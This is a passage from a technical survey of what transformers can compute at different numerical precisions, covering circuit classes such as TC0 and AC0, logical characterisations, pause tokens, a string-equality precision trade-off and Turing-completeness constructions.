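The tables work as they do for hard attention. Each is a circuit with a NOT gate for each input bit, an AND gate for each possible input, and an OR gate for each output bit. A function with c log n input bits has 2^(c log n) = nᶜ possible inputs, so its circuit has depth 3 and at most nᶜ + c log n + m gates, where m is the number of output bits.

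For n = 1,024 and c = 2, the input has 20 bits and the table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, which is n². With 20 output bits, the circuit has at most 1,048,616 gates. A score depends on two 20-bit vectors, so its table has 2⁴⁰ = n⁴ rows, which is still polynomial. If the input could have n bits, the table would have 2¹⁰²⁴ rows, or about 10³⁰⁸. Doubling n to 2,048 quadruples the number of rows when the input has c log₂ n bits, but squares it when the input has n bits.

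The attention sum depends on all n vectors, so a lookup table for it would be too large. Threshold gates can add n numbers in constant depth by counting the 1s in all binary columns at once. For 1,024 numbers, each count takes at most 11 bits, so the first step reduces the problem to adding 11 numbers, and further steps of constant depth finish the addition. AC0 circuits cannot add n numbers because the last bit of the sum is the parity of the last column, which they cannot compute.

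The terms in the sum are floats with p/2 bits for the significant digits and p/2 bits for the exponent. The circuit first shifts them to a common scale, which turns them into whole numbers of at most 2,058 bits when p = 20. It adds them exactly and keeps the leading 10 bits, counting the sign, so the relative error is at most 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%. This step also depends on log precision, because an exponent with O(log n) bits is at most polynomially large, so the shifted numbers have polynomially many bits. A longer exponent could make them exponentially long.

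If adding n floats takes depth d⊕, the steps of one layer have the following depths:

| Step | Depth |
|---|---|
| Look up the score of every pair of positions | 3 |
| Add up the scores at each position | d⊕ |
| Multiply each vector by its score and divide by the sum of the scores | 3 |
| Add up the results | d⊕ |
| Combine the heads' outputs with the old vector | 3 |

Looking up the initial vectors takes another three levels, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

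3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d.

For 32 layers, the circuit depth is 291 + 64d⊕, regardless of the input length n. Since the depth is constant and the size is polynomial in n, log-precision transformers recognise only languages in non-uniform TC0.

### One algorithm for all the circuits

An upper bound of non-uniform TC0 is hard to interpret because the class contains undecidable languages, such as a unary encoding of the halting problem. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore prove that a Turing machine with O(log n) bits of memory can construct the circuit for each input length n.

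To write a lookup table, the machine counts through all nᶜ possible inputs and prints an AND gate for each. It then counts through them again for every output bit, computes the function on each input, and connects the matching AND gate to that bit's OR gate if the bit is 1. In the example, the table has a million rows, but the counter has only 20 bits. The second condition in the definition of p-precision ensures that the machine has enough memory to compute the function. The non-uniform theorem does not need that condition, since the tables exist even if no algorithm can fill them in.

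The machine must also connect the tables and adders without storing a list of where each one begins. It pads all copies of a component to the same size with unused gates. It can then calculate the gate number of the j-th copy's output, so it only has to store a few counters, such as the current layer and position. This places log-precision transformers in L-uniform TC0, and therefore in P.

### Problems that log-precision transformers cannot solve

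A log-precision transformer can recognise only languages in uniform TC0, which lies inside L, the class of problems solvable with memory logarithmic in the input length. These languages are therefore no harder than the hardest problems in L, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of two-way links.

Most proofs that log-precision transformers cannot solve a specific problem depend on unproved conjectures that certain complexity classes are not contained in uniform TC0. If a problem is complete for a class, every problem in that class reduces to it, so if a log-precision transformer could solve it, the whole class would be inside uniform TC0.

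| Problem | Complete for | Out of reach if |
|---|---|---|
| Is a formula such as (0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1) true? | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Does Ax = b have a solution without negative entries? | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Does a given context-free grammar generate a given string? | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Can some assignment make a given formula with variables true? | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |

To show that the two problems in P are outside TC0, it is enough to assume L ≠ P, because TC0 is contained in L. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the second problem as finding x with Ax = b, but the version known to be P-complete requires x to have no negative entries. If negative entries are allowed, circuits of depth about (log n)² can solve the system. Showing that this easier version is outside TC0 requires a stronger conjecture.

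A context-free grammar is a list of rules that each replace one symbol with a string, such as S → (S)S. In the third problem, the input includes the grammar, which may contain rules that replace a symbol with nothing. The result does not mean that transformers fail on every language with a context-free grammar, because some of these languages, such as balanced brackets, are in TC0.

The formulas in the first row show how small the difference between an easy and a hard task can be. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, points out that transformers can check whether such a formula is correctly written, which amounts to matching brackets, but cannot determine whether it is true unless TC0 = NC1. The result that Mamba cannot track five objects also depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

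All these limits apply to a transformer that answers after a single pass. The proof does not cover chain of thought, because there the transformer takes its own output as new input.

### Transformers as sentences of logic

In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) translate each such transformer into one logical sentence, the same for all input lengths, that holds for exactly the strings the transformer accepts. The sentence is written in first-order logic with majority. In this logic, one can state that position i of a string contains an a, compare two positions, or refer to individual bits of a position's number. Statements can also begin with "for all i", "for some i" or "for at least half of all i", the last of which is the majority quantifier, written M.

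For example, the following sentence describes the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by equally many b's:

Mi a(i) ∧ Mj b(j) ∧ ¬∃k ∃l (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k)

In words, at least half of the symbols are a's, at least half are b's, and no b comes before an a. The first two conditions both hold only if there are as many a's as b's. The string aabbbb fails because only two of its six symbols are a's, and abab fails because its first b comes before its second a.

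The proof goes through circuits instead of translating the transformer directly into logic. David Mix Barrington, Neil Immerman and Howard Straubing showed in 1990 that this logic describes exactly the languages in log-time-uniform TC0. Log-time uniformity is stricter than L-uniformity. It requires an algorithm that can identify any gate's type, and determine whether two given gates are connected, in O(log n) steps, which is barely enough time to read the gates' numbers.

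A transformer meets this condition because it repeats the same components at every position. Merrill and Sabharwal give each component a block of gates whose size is a power of two. The first binary digits of a gate's number then give the number of its block, and the remaining digits give its place inside the block.

With the stricter condition, one limit on transformers can be proved without relying on an unproven conjecture. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that log-time-uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s, which is the number of ways to choose one 1 from each row so that no two are in the same column. Log-precision transformers therefore cannot compute it either.

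Integer division is among the hardest problems in this class. So for every log-precision transformer and every input, the transformer's answer is one particular bit of the quotient of two integers that can be defined from the input in first-order logic without majority.

The translation works in only one direction. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that transformers cannot express many of the sentences in this logic. They also conjecture that sentences with at most two nested levels of quantifiers are enough to describe every log-precision transformer.

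### Polynomial precision leads to the same class

If these limits depended on the logarithm, a somewhat longer number format might escape them. Chiang proves that it does not. Transformers stay in log-time-uniform TC0 in each of these cases:

| Attention | Arithmetic | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated | exact fractions | rational weights and no layer normalization |
| Softmax | floats with polynomially many bits | sums are exact before they are rounded |
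| Softmax | exact real numbers | the output is at least 2^(−q(n)) away from the decision threshold, for a polynomial q |

With exact fractions, the numbers get longer in every layer. The sum of n fractions with k bits each can have a denominator of about nk bits, so L layers turn p-bit position vectors into numbers of O(pnᴸ) bits. For p = 10, n = 1,024 and two layers, this is roughly 10 million bits. The length is still polynomial because the number of layers is fixed, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply, divide and compare numbers of polynomial length.

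This does not contradict the prime encoding theorem, which allows any function with a short output as the step after attention. In Chiang's model, that step is an ordinary feedforward network, which only does arithmetic and comparisons. Chiang has to restrict the functions because a lookup table for an n-bit value has 2ⁿ rows. Merrill and Sabharwal's first proof does the opposite, keeping the numbers short and allowing almost any function that needs little memory.

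Long floats cause a different difficulty, because shifting all terms to a common scale could produce numbers of exponential length if the exponents have polynomially many bits. Chiang therefore sorts the terms into groups with similar exponents and adds each group exactly. The gaps between groups are so wide that only the largest group sum and the sign of the second largest can affect the rounded result. For the exponential function and the square root, the circuits sum the first terms of a power series, and the number of terms they need is proportional to p.

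The third case covers exact softmax transformers if the gap between acceptance and rejection does not shrink too fast. With enough bits, the total error stays smaller than the gap, so the rounded computation gives the same answers. Chiang adds that O(log n) bits keep the error below 1/q(n) for any fixed polynomial q. So if the gap shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial, rounding to c log n bits for a suitable c changes no answers, which is another reason to assume log precision.

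Chiang's theorems also need weights and position vectors whose digits are easy to compute, although the statements for softmax attention omit this condition. Without a condition on the weights, the transformer that compares the share of 1s with Chaitin's Ω would be a counterexample. It recognises an undecidable language, and its gap shrinks only polynomially, because for all large n the distance between Ω and any fraction k/n is greater than 1/n³.

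Svete and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for padded transformers, which receive polynomially many blank symbols after the input and can use those positions for extra parallel computation. With logarithmic precision, these transformers recognise exactly the languages in L-uniform TC0, and polynomial precision does not let them recognise any more. Longer numbers can hold more intermediate values, but the number of layers is still fixed. Svete and colleagues conjecture that without padding, transformers with O(log n) bits per position cannot recognise every language in TC0.

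Chiang acknowledges that polynomial precision is far more than anyone could use in practice. The theorem is useful because it shows that the limits on log-precision transformers still hold when the numbers are much longer.

### Objections to the model

Real hardware uses 8, 16 or 32 bits per number, whatever the length of the input. Upper bounds proved for log-precision transformers still apply, because a fixed number of bits is a special case of "at most c log n". Fixed-precision transformers therefore cannot do anything that log-precision transformers cannot.

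Theorists do not study fixed precision alone because, Merrill and Sabharwal argue, it makes transformers look weaker than they are in practice. When attention is spread equally over n tokens, each token gets a weight of 1/n, which a fixed format rounds to 0 once n is large enough. They calculate that this happens only beyond about 67 million tokens for 16-bit floats with five exponent bits, far more than current models accept, but beyond about 2,000 for an 8-bit format. A theoretical model whose precision grows slowly with n describes the 16-bit case better.

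A construction showing that transformers with c log n bits of precision can do something applies to hardware only up to some input length, which depends on c. For example, a transformer that needs 3 log n bits per number works in a 32-bit integer format only up to about 1,600 symbols, since 3 log 1,600 is about 32 (with logs in base 2).

The bounds are also asymptotic. They rule out a transformer that is correct on inputs of every length, but a large enough transformer can solve any of the problems above for all inputs up to a fixed length. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this and call for an analysis of small n.

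The constant c can be in the thousands. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 bits, and log n is 17 at the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, so c is about 3,900. A lookup table for one such vector would have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rows, which counts as polynomial in n only because c is treated as a constant. The proof in the logic paper avoids such tables for the transformer's layers by building circuits for the actual matrix multiplications. These circuits are much smaller because their size is polynomial in the length of the vectors, but the resulting limits are still asymptotic.

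Ignoring constant factors also hides what individual bits contribute, because a theorem that covers c log n bits for every constant c treats 20 bits and 40 bits alike. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) criticises earlier lower-bound proofs for treating precision as a technical detail. It argues that precision is fundamental to what a transformer can express, and studies this using the task of checking whether two strings are equal.

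Another objection is that the model in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* lets the scoring function and the feedforward step be any functions that a Turing machine can compute in O(log n) bits of memory, while real layers are much more limited. This doesn't weaken the upper bound, because a feedforward network on O(log n)-bit numbers meets the condition and so the theorem covers it. The logic paper instead assumes standard linear maps, softmax, layer normalization and ReLU.

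For a positive result, such freedom would be misleading, because the internal functions could do all the work. When Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers can evaluate threshold circuits, they therefore use only simple components: saturated attention, the fraction i/n as the label of position i, and linear functions followed by a threshold. The input contains a description of the circuit and the bits on which to evaluate it. Two transformer layers evaluate one level of gates:

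1. Each token that describes a gate's input holds a pointer to an earlier gate. It attends to that gate and copies its value.
2. Each gate attends equally to its own input tokens, which gives the share of them that are 1, and compares this share with its threshold.

A transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d given as input. If it receives the right circuit for each input length as advice, it can recognise even undecidable languages in non-uniform TC0. The uncomputable information is then in the advice, and the transformer's numbers need only O(log n) bits.

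## What a fixed number of bits rules out in transformers

Attention adds up one term for every position, so using a fixed number of bits per number causes problems on long inputs.

A head that spreads its attention evenly over n positions gives each one a weight of 1/n, which rounds to 0 when n is large enough. In a fixed-point format with eight bits after the binary point, this happens for every n above 512, so a head that uses these weights to compute the share of 1s in a string returns 0.

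Floats can represent much smaller weights, but their sums fail sooner. In bfloat16, which has eight significant bits, the next number after 256 is 258. The sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between them and rounds back to 256, so a running sum of ones stops at 256.

| Format | Significant bits | A running sum of ones stops at |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 |
| float16 | 11 | 2,048 |
| float32 | 24 | 16,777,216 |

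When all attention scores are 0, the denominator of the softmax is a sum of ones. If a bfloat16 computation rounds after every addition, this sum stops growing at 256, so every position in a longer input gets the weight 1/256. The weighted sum then stops growing at 1, after 256 symbols equal to 1. For a string of 1,024 symbols, of which 256 are 1s, the head returns 1 instead of ¼, the same answer as for a string that contains only 1s.

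Hardware often adds short numbers in a longer accumulator. A float32 accumulator raises the limit for bfloat16 terms from 256 to 16,777,216 but does not remove it. When the hardware rounds the finished sum back to bfloat16, 1,001 becomes 1,000. Adding the terms in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, avoids the early stop because it keeps the partial sums similar in size, but the result still has only eight significant bits.

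### Constant precision and AC0

With a constant number of bits per number, transformers recognise only languages in AC0. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved this under three assumptions about the arithmetic:

- Every operation rounds its result to the nearest representable number.
- Sums run in a fixed order, with rounding after each addition.
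- A result that is too large becomes the largest representable number.

The theorem allows vectors with polynomially many entries, and different weights and position vectors for every input length.

The TC0 proofs for log precision mostly add exactly and round at the end. With rounding after each addition, the result depends on the order of the terms, so the usual circuits for adding n numbers no longer apply. Li and colleagues instead treat the addition as a finite automaton that reads the terms one by one and whose state is the current sum. Adding the same term to two sums, with rounding, never makes the smaller one larger than the other. The sum therefore behaves like the state of Mamba at constant precision. If the automaton keeps reading the same block of terms, the sum after each block eventually stops changing. In the fixed-point numbers from −3.75 to 3.75, for example, repeatedly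 adding 3 and then −2 to a sum that starts at 0 gives 1 after the first pair and 1.75 after every later pair.

Such an automaton cannot cycle through several states, and AC0 circuits can simulate every automaton without such cycles. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole transformer stays within AC0. It therefore cannot recognise PARITY on inputs of every length, or decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s. Writing O(log n) tokens of chain of thought does not take it beyond AC0, because only polynomially many chains of that length are possible and a circuit can check them all in parallel.

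The depth of these circuits depends on the number of states, so the argument does not extend to log precision. For fixed-point numbers with O(log n) bits, Li and colleagues use a different proof to get an upper bound of TC0, again with rounding after every addition. They leave open whether this bound also holds for floating-point numbers.

If the vectors may have polynomially many entries, constant-precision transformers recognise every language in non-uniform AC0. With O(log n) entries, they recognise strictly fewer languages. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider the constant-precision model somewhat less informative for comparing transformer variants, since it puts them all inside AC0. But AC0 is a large class, and more recent work has found differences within it.

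### A logic that only looks back

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, describe exactly which languages one kind of fixed-precision transformer can recognise. It uses softmax attention and no position vectors, and each position attends only to earlier ones. The languages are those that a small temporal logic can define. Its formulas can state that the current symbol is an a, combine statements with "and" and "not", and use an operator P, where Pφ means that φ was true at some earlier position. To classify a string, one evaluates the formula just after the last symbol. For example,

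P(c ∧ P(b ∧ P a))

describes the strings that contain an a, later a b, and later still a c. The logic can also describe the strings that begin with a, by stating that some position has an a and nothing before it.

The logic cannot describe the strings that end with a, as *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also notes. As a string gets longer, a statement of the form Pφ can change from false to true but never back. A formula contains only finitely many such statements, so its truth value eventually stops changing as a is extended to ab, aba, abab and so on, even though each extension changes whether the string ends with a. PARITY fails for the same reason on the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on. The logic defines the languages whose smallest automaton never returns to a state after leaving it.

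In this model, every number comes from a finite set. A sum that is too large becomes infinity, and dividing by infinity gives 0. The attention weights of a position add up to about 1, and no nonzero weight can be smaller than the smallest positive number in the set, so only a limited number of positions can have nonzero weight. Li and Cotterell call this limit the maximum attention span. Because of it, a formula can describe every attention sum by counting only up to a fixed number. For example, P(a ∧ P a) means "at least two earlier a's".

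The limit does not hold for every way of rounding. In the bfloat16 example, the denominator stops at 256 instead of becoming infinite, so any number of positions can each have weight 1/256. This proof does not cover that case, though the AC0 theorem still does.

To show that a transformer can compute every formula, Li and Cotterell give each formula its own entry in the vectors, which is 1 where the formula is true and 0 elsewhere. For Pφ, a head attends equally to all earlier positions where φ is true. If there are more of them than the attention span allows, all the weights round to 0 and the head wrongly reports that there are none. A second layer repairs the error. Here is an example with an attention span of one position:

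| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ is true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pφ according to the first layer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both rows above are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An earlier position has a 1 in the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pφ after combining both layers with "or" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer is wrong at positions 4 and 5, which each have two earlier positions where φ is true. The third row never contains more 1s than the attention span, so the second layer can attend to them without losing any weights.

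Softmax attention at fixed precision is therefore weaker than hard attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that decoders with hard attention and no position vectors recognise exactly the star-free languages. These include the language of strings that end with *a*, which a decoder can recognise because a hard-attention head can pick the latest position.

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with five random seeds and three learning rates. At least one run reached 100% accuracy on each of the five languages that the logic can define, but no run did on any of the others. The best accuracy was 52.1% on PARITY, 64.8% on a language that depends on the last symbol, and 87.7% on brackets without nesting. An LSTM reached 100% on all the languages.

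These results match the theory, but rounding cannot fully explain them. The models used 32-bit floats, and Li and Cotterell note that no test string exceeded the attention span, so the heads could have attended equally to every position. The failures at these lengths therefore reflect the solutions that training reaches more than the limits of the number format.

### Precision inside and outside attention

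A transformer that rounds its activations to a fixed number of bits may still use longer numbers while it computes attention. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) compares transformers with and without these longer numbers. If all numbers have a constant number of bits, the transformers recognise the languages of the logic above. If the numbers inside attention may have O(log n) bits, where n is the input length, they recognise the languages of C-RASP, a small programming language that can count symbols and compare the counts.

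With the longer numbers, a transformer can check whether brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep, which the logic cannot do. At every position, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones must lie between 0 and 4, and at the end it must be 0. The attention step has to calculate these counts exactly, but it only has to output a yes-or-no answer.

The same difference affects length generalisation, which means learning from short strings to classify strings of any length. Yang and colleagues ask how long the training strings must be to distinguish any two transformers of a given size that recognise different languages. They assume an ideal learner that sees every string up to that length and fits them all perfectly. With constant precision throughout, a length exponential in the transformer's size is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. With O(log n) bits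 inside attention and at least two layers, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length.

If an algorithm could compute such a length, it would also be possible to find out whether a given transformer accepts any string at all, by comparing it on all strings up to that length with a transformer that rejects everything. But for a given system of equations, such as x · y = z, a two-layer C-RASP program can be written that accepts only strings whose letter counts solve the system. The program accepts some string exactly if the system has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every system whether such a solution exists.

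The negative result concerns the worst case among all transformers of a given size, so short training strings may still be enough for a particular language. The positive result is little reassurance in practice, because a length exponential in the size of a modern model is far longer than any string in a training set.

### Pause tokens and padding

Pause tokens are the blank symbols that padded transformers receive after the input. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) study transformers whose vectors have O(log n) entries, with fixed-point numbers and the same rounding rules as Li and colleagues. With polynomially many pause tokens, these transformers recognise exactly the languages in AC0 at constant precision and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision.

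The construction resembles Merrill and Sabharwal's for evaluating threshold circuits, with two layers for each level of gates. Here, pause tokens stand for the gates and wires, and the position vectors describe how they are connected. At constant precision, the sum over a gate's inputs is too coarse to show whether half of a thousand inputs are 1, but it does show whether any are. This is enough to evaluate OR gates and, after negation, AND gates.

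This works in one attention step because of how the model treats overflow. When numbers are limited to the range from −3.75 to 3.75, a denominator that is a sum of ones stops at 3.75, and 1/3.75 rounds to ¼, so the weights never become zero. In Li and Cotterell's model the weights do become zero, and even a simple "is there any" check needs the second layer.

Without pause tokens, a constant-precision transformer has only n positions, and circuits whose size is at most some fixed power of n can simulate it. Some AC0 languages require larger circuits, so pause tokens strictly increase what these transformers can do. London and Kanade prove this for non-uniform transformers. For uniform ones, they prove a weaker version with a fixed number of layers and more than polynomially many pause tokens.

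They also found that two-layer decoders could learn PARITY with pause tokens but apparently not without them. Because PARITY is outside AC0, no constant-precision transformer can recognise it at every length, even with pause tokens. The experiment therefore shows only that the precision was sufficient at the lengths tested.

Svete and colleagues extended these equivalences to transformers with saturated attention and with other vector lengths. Given enough padding and at least about log n bits in total at each position, what a transformer can compute depends only on its precision and number of layers. It therefore matters how those bits are divided, since log n one-bit entries give AC0, while a few entries of log n bits give TC0.

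Extra depth can make up for low precision. A padded transformer that repeats a block of layers about (log n)ᵈ times, with d at least 1, recognises the same languages as circuits of that depth. These circuits have threshold gates if the precision grows with the input, and only AND, OR and NOT gates if it is constant. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with depth O(log n) can replace a threshold gate with n inputs, so a constant-precision transformer can do everything a growing-precision one can if it increases its repetitions by a factor of about log n. For example, it can compute PARITY in about log n repetitions by combining the symbols in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on.

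### A task for which one bit decides

All these results treat 4 bits and 16 bits alike, since both are constants. Chakrabarti and colleagues show that a single bit of precision can matter. Their task is to decide whether two binary strings, y and z, are equal, given that y, read as a number, is at most z. They consider one-layer softmax transformers with one head, which outputs a single number, the weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. For every p, such a transformer can solve the task on strings of 2p − 1 bits with p bits of fixed-point precision, but not with p − 1. For example, it can compare 15-bit strings with 8 bits of precision, but not with 7.

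The impossibility proof uses communication complexity, like the older proofs about function composition. Alice knows y, Bob knows z, and Alice may send Bob one message. The tokens for y come first, so Alice adds up their contributions to the numerator and the denominator and sends Bob both sums, which takes 2q bits if the transformer uses q bits per number. Bob adds the contributions of the remaining tokens, divides, applies the feedforward network and gets the answer.

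If 2^q were smaller than 2^p − 1, there would be fewer messages than strings, so two strings, y and a larger y′, would produce the same message. Suppose Bob has z = y′. The correct answer is "yes" if Alice has y′ and "no" if Alice has y, but Bob cannot tell these cases apart. Therefore q must be at least p, regardless of the weights or the size of the feedforward network. This count omits the position of the binary point, which Bob also has to know because the paper's format lets it vary between numbers.

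The construction uses the numerator for the first p bits of the strings and the denominator for the other p − 1. For p = 8, the format holds whole numbers from −127 to 127, and anything beyond that becomes infinite. Let A and B be the numbers formed by the first eight bits of y and z, and C and D those formed by the last seven. The head computes

(A − B + 1) / ((127 − C) + D),

where 127 − C is simply C with every bit flipped.

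| Case | Numerator | Denominator | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = z | 1 | 127 | about 1/128 |
| The first eight bits differ | 0 or negative | any | 0 or negative |
| Only the last seven bits differ | 1 | above 127, so infinite | 0 |

The table assumes that y ≤ z, which means that A ≤ B and, if A = B, that C ≤ D. A small feedforward network then checks whether the quotient has the value it takes when the strings are equal.

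To keep the two halves separate, the tokens for the last seven bits have the value 0, so they affect only the denominator. The tokens for the first eight bits have large values and small attention weights. They determine the numerator but add only about 0.14 per string to the denominator, and rounding removes this amount.

Using exactly p bits also requires a special input format. The leading bit of A is worth 128, which is too large for the number format, so it appears twice in the input, worth 64 each time. Extra tokens subtract 127 before the network adds A and add it back later, to keep the running sum in range. If the first eight bits of y are all 1s, the sum still reaches 128, a case the published proof does not treat separately. For an input format in which every bit appears once, Chakrabarti and colleagues prove a gap of two bits instead of one.

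For floats, the result is equally tight only for linear attention, which omits the exponential function and the denominator. For softmax attention, the construction needs about log(m/2) more bits than the lower bound for strings of m bits, or about six more when m = 101. The float versions also require each token to contain several bits of a string, so that the network can build a float's exponent directly.

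In their experiments, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with two heads in 32-bit floats and then rounded them to fewer bits. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over ten runs, where guessing would give 50:

| String length | 32-bit float | 12 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.5 | 72.4 |
| 30 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 64.6 |
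| 50 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 71.2 | 58.7 |

For networks of this size, the communication argument rules out perfect accuracy on strings with more than ten times as many bits as each number. Accuracy falls as precision falls, but it doesn't drop sharply at that limit. With 8-bit numbers, the limit is 80 bits, and the networks were still right 94.2% of the time on strings of 100 bits. With 4-bit numbers, the limit is 40 bits, but accuracy was only 72.4% on strings of 15 bits. Ordinary rounding errors in trained weights seem to reduce accuracy on strings well below the theoretical limit. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to about 20 percentage points. Training the networks further with rounding in place changed the averages only modestly.

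How the bits were divided between the fraction and the exponent also mattered. On strings of 50 bits, 8-bit floats with three bits after the binary point reached 87.6%, while those with two bits after the point and a longer exponent reached 59.3%, even though the communication argument applies equally to both formats.

Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why language models lose accuracy when they are quantised, or rounded to fewer bits. They cite BERT-base, whose average score on a set of language tasks fell from 84.06% to 79.61% with 8-bit activations. The theorem can explain little of this loss directly, because it assumes that every operation rounds to p bits, including each step of a sum. Quantised models often store short numbers but calculate with longer ones. If a model with 8-bit activations keeps its partial sums in 32 bits, the theorem's limit depends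 on the 32 bits.

The limit also rises with the number of heads and the length of their vectors. For a layer with 32 heads and 128-entry vectors, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the argument does not rule out comparing strings of up to 32 × 129 × 8 = 33,024 bits at 8-bit precision.

The proof covers only one layer, while BERT-base has 12. A second layer makes comparing strings much easier if the vectors are long enough to label the positions. The first layer can pair each symbol of z with the corresponding symbol of y, and the second only has to check whether any pair differs. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that the techniques to prove a similar trade-off for several layers don't yet exist.

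## Turing completeness with small numbers and external memory

A Turing machine needs unlimited memory, but no single number has to hold it. A transformer can write its memory out as tokens and read them back, and a recurrent network can use a stack or a tape outside its activations. Each token or tape cell then holds one item from a fixed list. The network still has to find the right item, which can also require precision.

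### A Turing machine's history written as tokens

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) gave the first proof that transformers can simulate every Turing machine. The journal version, *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), added a bound on the precision. The transformer in the proof uses saturated attention and has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which generates tokens and can attend to the encoder and to its own earlier tokens.

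The decoder writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the machine's state, the symbol under its head and the direction of its last move. A machine with 10 states and 4 tape symbols needs at most 80 different tokens after the start. No token contains the tape, so the decoder has to work out the next symbol from the history, which takes three layers:

1. A feedforward network applies the machine's rule. From the state and the symbol, it computes the next state, the symbol to write and the next move.
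2. An attention head averages all moves so far, counting a move to the right as 1 and a move to the left as −1. After steps 0 to i, this gives c/(i + 1), where c is the cell that the head will visit next.
3. Another attention head finds the last step at which the machine was on cell c and copies the symbol it wrote there.

To find that step, the network must compare c with the cell cⱼ of every earlier step j. It only has the fractions c/(i + 1) and cⱼ/(j + 1), which have different denominators. The position vectors therefore contain 1/(i + 1) and 1/(j + 1). Attention multiplies each fraction by the other step's value, which gives both the denominator (i + 1)(j + 1). The full dot product is

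zⱼ = (c − cⱼ)/((i + 1)(j + 1)) + 1/(3(i + 1)²(j + 1)²)

and the head attends to the step where zⱼ is closest to 0. If cⱼ differs from c, the distance from 0 is at least 2/(3(i + 1)²). If they are equal, it is at most half of that, and it is smallest for the latest visit. This second term is the reason why the position vectors also contain 1/i².

Suppose the machine moves right, right, left, left and right in steps 0 to 4. It will then be on cell 1, and the head compares these values:

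| Step j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance of zⱼ from 0 | 0.2133 | 0.0033 | 0.0652 | 0.0008 | 0.0405 |

The machine was on cell 1 in steps 1 and 3, and the head correctly picks step 3. If the machine has never visited the next cell, that cell lies to the right of every cell it has visited, and the head picks the step just before. The machine moves at every step, so it cannot have been on the same cell then. The network therefore detects this case and uses a blank, or the next input symbol if the machine is still reading its input.

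### How many bits t steps take

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, describe this construction's precision as arbitrary, while Qiao and colleagues list it under log precision. The proof supports both descriptions because it allows activations to be any rational numbers but uses only short ones. The average in the second layer is a whole number between −t and t, divided by the number of steps, so its denominator stays small, unlike that of the prime encoding. The longest numbers are the zⱼ. After t steps, their denominators are at most 3t⁴ and their numerators about 3t³, so roughly 7 log t bits are enough, or about 75 bits for 1,000 steps and 145 for a million. A stack stored in one neuron can need 2,000 bits after 1,000 steps, in addition to the bits for the input.

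Pérez and colleagues give the precision as log T(n) bits for a machine that runs for T(n) steps on an input of length n, which is correct up to a constant factor. T(n) can be much larger than n. If the machine runs for polynomially many steps, O(log n) bits are enough, but if it runs for 2ⁿ steps, the same construction needs about 7n bits. Some Turing machines run for longer than any computable function of n, so no such function bounds the precision for all of them.

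A different score can lower the constant. Lecture slides by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), *Transformers and Turing Machines*, use the position values 1/(i + 1), 1, i and i², and score an earlier step by

2c·cⱼ − cⱼ² + j/(2(i + 1)).

The first two terms are largest when cⱼ = c, and any other cell scores at least 1 less. The last term is at most ½, so it only breaks ties between visits to the same cell. In fixed-point arithmetic, roughly 3 log t bits are enough here, or about 30 bits for 1,000 steps.

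The construction fails with a fixed number of bits. The position vectors can take only finitely many values, so in a long enough input two positions i < j must share a vector. The encoder has no mask, so swapping the symbols at these positions cannot change the answer. But if the first i symbols are a's and the rest are b's, the swap puts a b before an a. The transformer therefore cannot recognise the strings in which all a's come before all b's, although a small finite automaton can. Pérez and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a more general theorem, that without position vectors only the proportions of the symbols matter.

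### Chain of thought at logarithmic precision

Language models are usually decoders without a separate encoder, and they use layer normalization, which prevents a vector from carrying an unbounded number such as i. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) adapted the simulation to such models in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, allowing c log(n + t) bits per number for n input symbols and t generated tokens.

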